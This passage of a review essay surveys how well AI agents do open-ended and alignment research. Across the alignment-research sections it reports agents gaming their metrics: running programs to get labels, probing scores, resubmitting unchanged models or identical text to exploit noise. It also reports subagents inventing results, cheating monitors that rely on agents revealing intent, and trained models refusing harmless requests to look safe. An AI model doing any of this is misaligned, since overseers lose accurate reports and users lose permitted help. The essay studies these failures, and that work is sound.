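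The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers talked to each other before settling on their answers, while the models worked alone. When a reader pointed this out in an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before their discussions, even researchers with strong confidence and a two-point gap between their scores agreed with others on only 59% of comparisons between proposals for different questions. The benchmark used different pairs, but the figure suggests that a researcher working alone might not have done much better than Fable 5.

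### Good judgment or shared opinion

Filtering removed most of the researchers' judgments. They were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion (18%), and requiring a two-point gap cut these to 19. (The benchmark is larger because it also compares proposals across questions.) Some of the removed judgments were probably noise. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions, and in 17% one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9%, a researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work.

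Other disagreements were about the research itself. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. These disagreements are what make a task fuzzy, and a filter that keeps only confident preferences with large score gaps can't distinguish them from careless mistakes. The remaining pairs are closer to crisp tasks than the original set. The earlier filter for resemblance to human proposals may also have removed unusual ideas before any researcher saw them.

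The filters also changed whose opinions counted. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, and four of the ten supplied none. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' sampled scores favoured the proposal marked worse in the answer key. If experimenters used the key as ground truth, an overseer who agreed with that majority would be marked wrong on all 16.

Even high agreement wouldn't prove good judgment. All ten researchers came from two closely connected organisations, and their instructions encouraged them to look for preferences that an experienced alignment researcher would share. They might agree because they have learned what makes a project succeed or the same fashions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the data can't show which explanation is right. *rTaste* (2026) also cites evidence that opinions of research ideas can change once somebody tries them.

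Some evidence suggests that models and researchers weigh the qualities of a proposal differently. Baig and colleagues asked five models to compare the proposals on single qualities. The models' ratings of importance closely matched their own preferences but barely predicted the researchers' choices. The researchers tended to choose proposals the models rated as more novel and less practical. A model could understand both proposals well and still lose marks because it gave novelty less weight than these researchers did.

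In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer some support for treating agreement with researchers as a sign of quality. They compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the ideas that researchers in four fields had pursued, and the models matched those ideas at only 18% of the human level. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their origin gave the lowest marks to those that no human paper shared. This makes it less likely that the models were finding good directions that people had overlooked, although the experts may share their fields' blind spots.

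### Scoring choices by their results

The alternative is to score a choice by its outcome. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model predicts which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark, and its answer is checked against published scores. However, *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) points out that forecasting a result is different from choosing what to do next. A researcher may learn less from the idea with the better expected score.

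Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, come closer to scoring the choice itself. Both had worked on MLE-bench and PaperBench. In their eight tasks, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. A weak programmer with good ideas can therefore do well. The measure is how much computing time the model saves compared with a human expert:

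$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here s is the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores, and C(s) is the computing time each took to reach it. For whichever did worse, C(s) is its whole budget. If an expert ends a 40-hour budget with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, M is 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared models with the best human attempt at each task. Of the 20 models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an M of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). On these tasks, the best current model chooses experiments more efficiently than experts do. This advantage is in speed. Exceeding the expert's final score does not raise M, and the models' final scores have improved more slowly than their efficiency.

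These results seem to conflict with TASTE, where no model did much better than chance. The two benchmarks did not test the same models, and TASTE's answers are noisy, so the contrast may be partly an artefact. TasteVal also leaves out the hardest decisions. Its tasks have a fixed problem and a score that returns quickly, which Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge may make progress look greater than it is. TASTE describes it as uncertain whether judgment learned where results are easy to check will carry over to research where they aren't. Carrying out both proposals in each TASTE pair would help answer this. But each proposal is for a project that takes two people four months, and someone would still have to judge which result mattered more.

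## How high-scoring agents do on open-ended research

TASTE and TasteVal each score one kind of decision, but in a real project the decisions depend on each other. An agent that starts with a good hypothesis may test it badly, drop it too soon and write up whatever is left. Learning whether agents with high scores on graded tasks can do research requires giving them a whole open question and judging the result.

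Peer review is an obvious way to judge open-ended research by agents. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, distrust this method. Generating papers takes little effort, so a developer can submit many and report only those accepted. Reviewers also disagree with each other. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would fail a second review.

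### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues use *shadow evaluations* instead. An agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

The team ran two of these evaluations, using papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper, with authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about how a language model's personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Its goal is a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

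The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It could delegate work to subagents and get AI reviews of its drafts from three outside tools and a subagent that saw only the finished paper. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets large enough for a substantial answer.

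| | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the scaffold. This surprised the people involved, since 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question before the runs had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

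The graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, and the personas agent found, interestingly, that training it only on the style of such answers did not. But neither paper made much progress on its question.

### Where the two projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and describe five failures. One is that the agents had a poor sense of what a publishable result requires. The tables agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them detected the change in the data, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Most of the evidence also came from tables the agent had altered itself, and it waited until the end to look for data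 that had changed in the real world.

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, such as that the personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

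The agents rarely started over. The tables agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but spent them on a paper arguing that what it had failed to build could not exist, rather than trying a seventh approach.

Both agents used their resources badly, although they could check their spending and the time left at any moment. Each finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

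Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but it got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped after five hours. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

These failures occurred even though the team had tried several simple fixes after pilot runs, including a minimum time for exploration, which a subagent could overrule. The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using the pilot logs, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example. A short program might still prevent some of the failures by counting pages or refusing to let an agent stop while it still has money. But better reminders probably would not have helped the tables agent think of a seventh approach.

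The faults in these two papers were in the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them, not in dishonesty. The agents started with claims that would have made more attractive papers and dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. That is a much better record than in *Into the Unknown*, where most papers failed the integrity checks. An overseer who checked only whether the reported numbers were real would have found little wrong with either paper.

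### A second model and a small sample

In the first tables run, OpenClaw crashed and reset 14 times, and the agent lost some of its context with each reset. To see whether the scaffold had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent improved on the first run by finding a real dataset that had changed over time, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Two different models in two different scaffolds failed in very similar ways, so a fault in OpenClaw probably doesn't explain the failures.

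Two questions are still a very small sample. The collaborators' median forecast gave an agent's paper a 30% chance of earning at least a weak accept. If that forecast were right for each paper, both would still fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). The rejections alone are therefore weak evidence, and the very low scores and detailed logs are more informative.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. But their main objections were specific, and the AI reviewers had raised many of the same ones. The study also lacks a human comparison, because the original authors worked for months and nobody asked another skilled researcher to answer either question in six days. Such a person might not have earned more than a 2 either, although they would probably have used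 the full six days.

The agents also had to submit a paper and had no option to report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design and their reading of the logs. Both models are now at least a generation old.

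The study also leaves open whether AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones, which they would need to do as overseers. They rejected both papers, as the experts did, but the study included no good paper, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same.

### METR's time horizons and judgment tasks

METR has compared more models on many more tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, it fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, roughly of the form

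$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time t, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

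METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

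Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR has also given models tasks that require judgment. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. In another, models score philosophical arguments, less well than people do. METR (2026) used a similar dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

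Accounts of the evaluation-design task appear to conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR describing newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than actual usefulness, or if the first covers a different set of designs. METR's wording describes a weak but improving ability, and Kinniment and colleagues likewise report improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

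METR's reports on single models show the same contrast. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By November, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

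### Looking for the property that makes the difference

The usual explanation for this contrast is that agents do best on tasks where they can check their own progress, partly because developers can train them on such tasks. A researcher with access to METR's data tested this and several related ideas. The researcher had GPT-5.4 enter the environment of each task in HCAST and RE-Bench and record about 25 properties, most of them yes or no. These included whether the agent can easily check its score, whether the task resembles common training tasks, whether a solution requires new ideas, and whether the agent may have to abandon a partly working solution.

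Longer tasks are harder for agents anyway, so the analysis looked at how far success on each task departed from what its length would predict:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(s_{m,i} - p_m(t_i)\right)$$

For task i, $s_{m,i}$ is the success rate of model m, and $p_m(t_i)$ is the rate that model's time-horizon curve predicts. The four models were two versions of Claude Opus and two of GPT-5. If d is 0.2, the models succeed 20 percentage points more often than the task's length suggests. A task property that explains why agents' abilities are uneven should correlate with d.

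The properties that the researcher had picked in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In the wider set, only one property reached statistical significance, which was whether an agent can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows. It barely did so, and on only one of three measures.

This doesn't refute the usual explanation, because METR's tasks in the analysis are all software tasks that a program can grade, and there are no tasks without a checkable answer to compare them with. Attempts that METR marked as failures because the agent cheated may also have obscured the pattern. The researcher still believes that agents' abilities are uneven, and suspects that familiarity and the chance to improve a score in small steps matter most. But nobody has yet shown which property of a task predicts that an agent will fail at it, so people who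 choose graded tasks as substitutes for open-ended ones have to rely on intuition about which differences matter.

### Research speed inside the companies

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. If agents lacked an ability that research depends on, one might expect the companies that use them most to see little benefit.

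METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

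Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the public argument is weaker than the one METR would have made with all its evidence. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that agents will either acquire research judgment in time or not need it.

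In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that, of the tasks OpenAI's researchers handed to agents, the agents had completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. They failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models, which Udinmwen (2026) calls complex inference coding in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

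These results cast some doubt on the idea that agents have mastered engineering and lack only judgment, because writing inference code is engineering. They are also lower than the time horizons suggest. With β equal to 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours should complete 90% of three-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate and finds that horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. He infers the projected horizons from models' scores on other benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

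But part of the gap is probably real. A METR task comes with everything needed to solve it, while a task from a colleague often depends on earlier decisions and existing code. ARE-bench showed how much agents' scores fall when graders check for those. The success rate also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. It understates agents' improvement if researchers give them harder work as they improve, and it overstates what agents could do with a whole project if researchers keep the work that needs the most judgment for themselves.

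### When better engineering is enough

Research can speed up a great deal without any improvement in the agents' judgment, as long as people supply it. Suppose engineering makes up a fraction f of the work on a project and agents make that part s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If engineering is 60% of the work and agents do it ten times faster, the project goes about 2.2 times faster. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, though the comparison is loose because METR measured growth in benchmark scores rather than hours of work. The speed-up here can't exceed 2.5 times unless agents also take over some of the remaining 40%.

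OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier post in the same series, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

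Another argument for using graded tasks as a proxy is that much of AI development may consist of improving known metrics, such as the time it takes to train a model to a given quality. METR's evidence that Mythos 5.2 was a large step forward came mainly from a contest of this sort, in which an agent has to speed up the training of a small language model. The tasks in a benchmark like RE-Bench are close to the actual work of improving such metrics. An agent that picks poor research questions could still contribute a lot to this work, because people chose the question long ago.

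Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving performance on well-specified objectives. If it depends mostly on well-specified objectives, their two rejected papers provide little evidence about how fast AI will advance, and critics who dismiss benchmarks because agents can't write a good conference paper are using the wrong test.

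The evidence is somewhat circular, though. Both METR's estimate and the index behind it measure progress by scores on well-specified tasks, where agents that are good at such tasks should help most. Epoch AI, the research group that created the original index, found a similar pattern in public data. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the three metrics showing acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. The defence also applies only to research that has a trusted metric. It doesn't show whether an agent can tell that an experiment is answering the wrong question.

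Engineering skill may predict research success less well than it once did. Suppose a project succeeds only if both the engineering and the judgment are good enough, and the chances are independent. With a 10% chance of adequate engineering and a 30% chance of adequate judgment, 3% of projects succeed. Raising the engineering chance to 90% raises the success rate to 27%, so better engineering scores would predict much better research. Raising it from 90% to 100% would add only three percentage points. The agents of 2025, which seldom got a replication to run, were in the first situation, where engineering is weak. The agents in the shadow evaluations look much more like the second, where engineering is already strong, so a higher MLE-bench score may be of little use in predicting the quality of their next paper.

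### Measuring the relationship directly

None of this evidence measures how closely engineering skill and research skill go together. To measure that, experimenters would have to score the same agents on both kinds of task, with the same scaffolds and budgets, across many agents and many questions. Shadow evaluations could supply the research scores. With 15 agents, 20 questions and $3,000 a run, model use alone would cost $900,000, and experts would have to review 300 papers. To keep graders from knowing which papers agents wrote, the experimenters could mix in papers by people who had worked on the same questions under the same limits.

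Noise in the grading would hide part of any relationship. If r is the true correlation, and ρ is the share of the variation in research scores that reflects real quality, the correlation that experimenters should expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{\rho}$$

Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that about half of the variation in NeurIPS review scores is subjective. If a single review therefore has a reliability of 0.5, and the engineering scores are exact, a true correlation of 0.8 between engineering scores and research quality would appear as 0.57. Averaging four independent reviews raises the reliability to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.72. This is one reason to have several experts grade each paper, even if only some of them worked on the original.

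A high correlation could also be misleading. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so even unrelated abilities will rise together across generations. It would be more informative to compare agents released at about the same time and check whether those with higher engineering scores also do better research. Qwen3.8-Max does far better on the code-only version of PaperBench than on ARE-bench, which suggests that an agent can be good at engineering without being as good at research, but this is only one model.

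Some of the data may already exist. METR has tested models both on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that require judgment, and could publish each model's scores side by side. OpenAI could compare its models' benchmark scores with their success on different kinds of delegated work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of unpublished papers, which would at least show whether the model that is best at engineering is also best at research. But with only three models, the two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in six.

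## Alignment research by agents that optimise a metric

Agents do their best research when they have a trusted score to raise, so one way to get alignment research from them is to frame alignment problems as tasks with such a score. Two projects at Anthropic did this in 2026. In both, the agents beat human researchers on the chosen metric, but it is harder to tell how much progress they made on the underlying problem.

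### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the problem of *weak-to-strong supervision*. People may eventually have to train AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge. To study this in advance, researchers use a small language model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the AI system. The small model labels the training data, with many mistakes, and the larger model learns from those labels. Ideally the larger model ends up better at the task than the small one, because it already has most of the ability required and the labels only need to bring it out.

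The metric is *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{result}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy on test data. $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the larger model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels, and $P_{\text{result}}$ is its accuracy when it learns from the teacher by the method under test. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the larger model to 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and one that brings it to 79% has a PGR of 0.95.

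The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.75, uses the larger model's internal representation of each example. It checks, among other things, whether examples with similar representations have the same label, and trains only on the half of the data where the labels fit best.

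The researchers were tuning existing methods, not trying to invent new ones, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. The agents also worked for a combined 800 hours and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, so some of the 0.97 may reflect tuning to that data.

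Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports tests of the methods on other data. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which is still about double the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system produced a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic says this trial used the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used one with a PGR of 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale.

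Wen and colleagues had tried to make their datasets hard to exploit, but the agents exploited them in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the programming data, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries. A limit on submissions would have helped only if it was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

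Some of these shortcuts also worked on the tests that should have exposed them. Each dataset had a second test set drawn from a different source or from harder problems. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data did well on those too, because the same patterns held there. An agent that runs the programs will get the right labels on any set of programs without finding out anything about learning from a weak teacher.

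### Ten alignment failures and the safeguards around them

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) moved from a stand-in problem to faults that language models actually have. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tries to reduce one of ten alignment failures in a small open-weight model. The failures include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in text the model is processing).

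Four agents first survey the literature on a failure. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each picks a method, describes it in a short paper and writes the code. If a monitoring model approves the code, the agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scores the result and posts it on a leaderboard that all five agents can see.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. It has the same form as PGR, with the untrained model as the baseline and perfection as the ceiling. If training raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, it has closed 75% of the gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks:

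$$G = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $c_b$ is the share closed on benchmark b. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% gives a score of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall.

| Safeguard | What it rules out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean over several benchmarks | Success on one benchmark alone | A shortcut that works on all of them |
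| Capability check on general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following | A collapse in these abilities | Smaller losses, and losses of other abilities |
| Monitor that reads the code before training | Copying a stronger model's answers, or training on benchmark data | Violations that the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Description fixed before the result is known | A rationale invented afterwards | A method that works for some other reason |
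| Held-out data in an account the agents can't open | Reading the test | Guessing what it contains |
| Held-out benchmark | Gains limited to the benchmarks that the agents optimised | A shortcut that also works on the held-out one |
| Open-ended audit | Gains limited to benchmark-style questions | Behaviour that the auditor doesn't provoke or recognise |

The first safeguard was essential. When Chen and colleagues had a team optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other such benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

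The capability check can miss large losses because it rejects a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lies entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 70%, each interval extends about six points either way, so a model can lose 12 points and pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall is within the margin of error, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* therefore goes too far in stating that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities.

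The monitor guards against cheating, which other projects have already encountered. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the team behind PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train language models, had to re-audit its leaderboard after agents built training data around held-out questions, copied from outside models, and submitted ready-made models in place of the one they had to train. In Chen and colleagues' project, a second check after each run found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, and one such attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard. None became a reported method. The check relies on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning, so it may miss more cheating by future models.

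### How far the gains carried over

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

The audits used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison, but the size of the improvement varied widely. For prompt injection, the leading method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to the safest rating, which is similar to the 79% of the gap it closed on the benchmarks.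 For deception, the rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the agents had closed 82% of the benchmark gap.

The two scales aren't equivalent, so these percentages are only a rough guide. But a method from the middle of the deception leaderboard matched the leading one in the audit, with a rating of 5.4. The later part of the search seems to have raised the benchmark score without making the model any more honest in conversation. Similarly, the median method on the prompt-injection leaderboard already achieved 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and treat the flattening as an open question.

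The agents also outscored people. Twenty-eight researchers, averaging 2.5 years in AI safety, proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, the agents closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea.

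However, the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For deception, Anthropic contrasts 85% for the agents, an average of the best methods from several runs, with 20% for people, an average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The comparison does show that many cheap experiments can beat a day of thinking without experiments. Anthropic argues that volume may make up for a lack of research judgment, which is plausible when, as with pass@k, a grader picks out the few attempts that succeed.

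In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had to produce training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising its score on Petri audits, which the main experiments had used as an independent test, so the near-match is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models.

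In week-long runs on two larger open-weight models, agents optimised for scores on an audit. On one model, the highest-scoring method reached 48 points, but the model also began refusing more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had set a limit on such refusals beforehand, and the best method within it scored 22. Of the 73 methods they rejected on this model, 69 broke that limit. They knew to check for refusals because refusing more is the obvious way to look safe, but they would not have set a limit on a side effect they hadn't thought of.

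### Three runs with less control

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, describes three runs in which four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard. Two runs lasted about 16 hours and the other lasted six, and each produced up to a couple of hundred submissions. To find out what the agents were doing, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without the competition. A judge model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted. An agent could lie in these check-ins, but the team found them surprisingly useful.

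In the first run, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could supply the rest when shown only some. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had done valuable work. Through the check-ins, the team found three lapses. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another had optimised directly against the held-out metric, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit noise in the scores. None of this ruined the result, but the researcher had missed it, and the team suspects that people who think a run went well will ask their AI tools for evidence that it did.

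In the second run, the agents had to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) that would survive further training. Their early submissions already got nearly the highest possible score, so they had little room to raise it. They devised harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and reached a result that the team considers correct and useful. A repeat with one fewer agent went similarly.

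The team calls this by far its most successful run and suggests that the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they couldn't raise the score any further. Another explanation is that a harder test is easy to think of on this task, since an agent can attack the backdoor with more training. Either way, the agents decided for themselves what evidence would be convincing, which agents rarely have to do on graded tasks. One task is too few to tell whether they could do this where a better test is less obvious.

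The third run was the most open-ended. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions by talking to it. Language models judged the post, and their scores were noisy. The same text got 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The agents soon noticed this and began to resubmit identical text. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

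An agent can raise its score by resubmitting the same text, because the leaderboard keeps each agent's best score. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical submissions will score on average nearly 1.9 points above the text's true level. That is more than the agent would gain from a single submission with an edit that improves the text by one point. Scoring the leading texts several more times and ranking them by their average would remove most of this advantage, though agents could still learn to please the judges.

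The researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed the scoring weights and gave them a draft that one researcher was writing. Each time, the agents soon went back to resubmitting. A rerun with a different model and no interventions went much the same way, and the researcher dismissed it entirely. The check-ins then revealed some real work. One agent, for example, restarted with a fresh context and began to gather data from a research forum, but gave this up when it lost first place. The team acknowledges that telling the agents which conclusion to argue for may have encouraged the gaming, so the run is not a fair test of open-ended research.

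### What people decided and what held-out tests can settle

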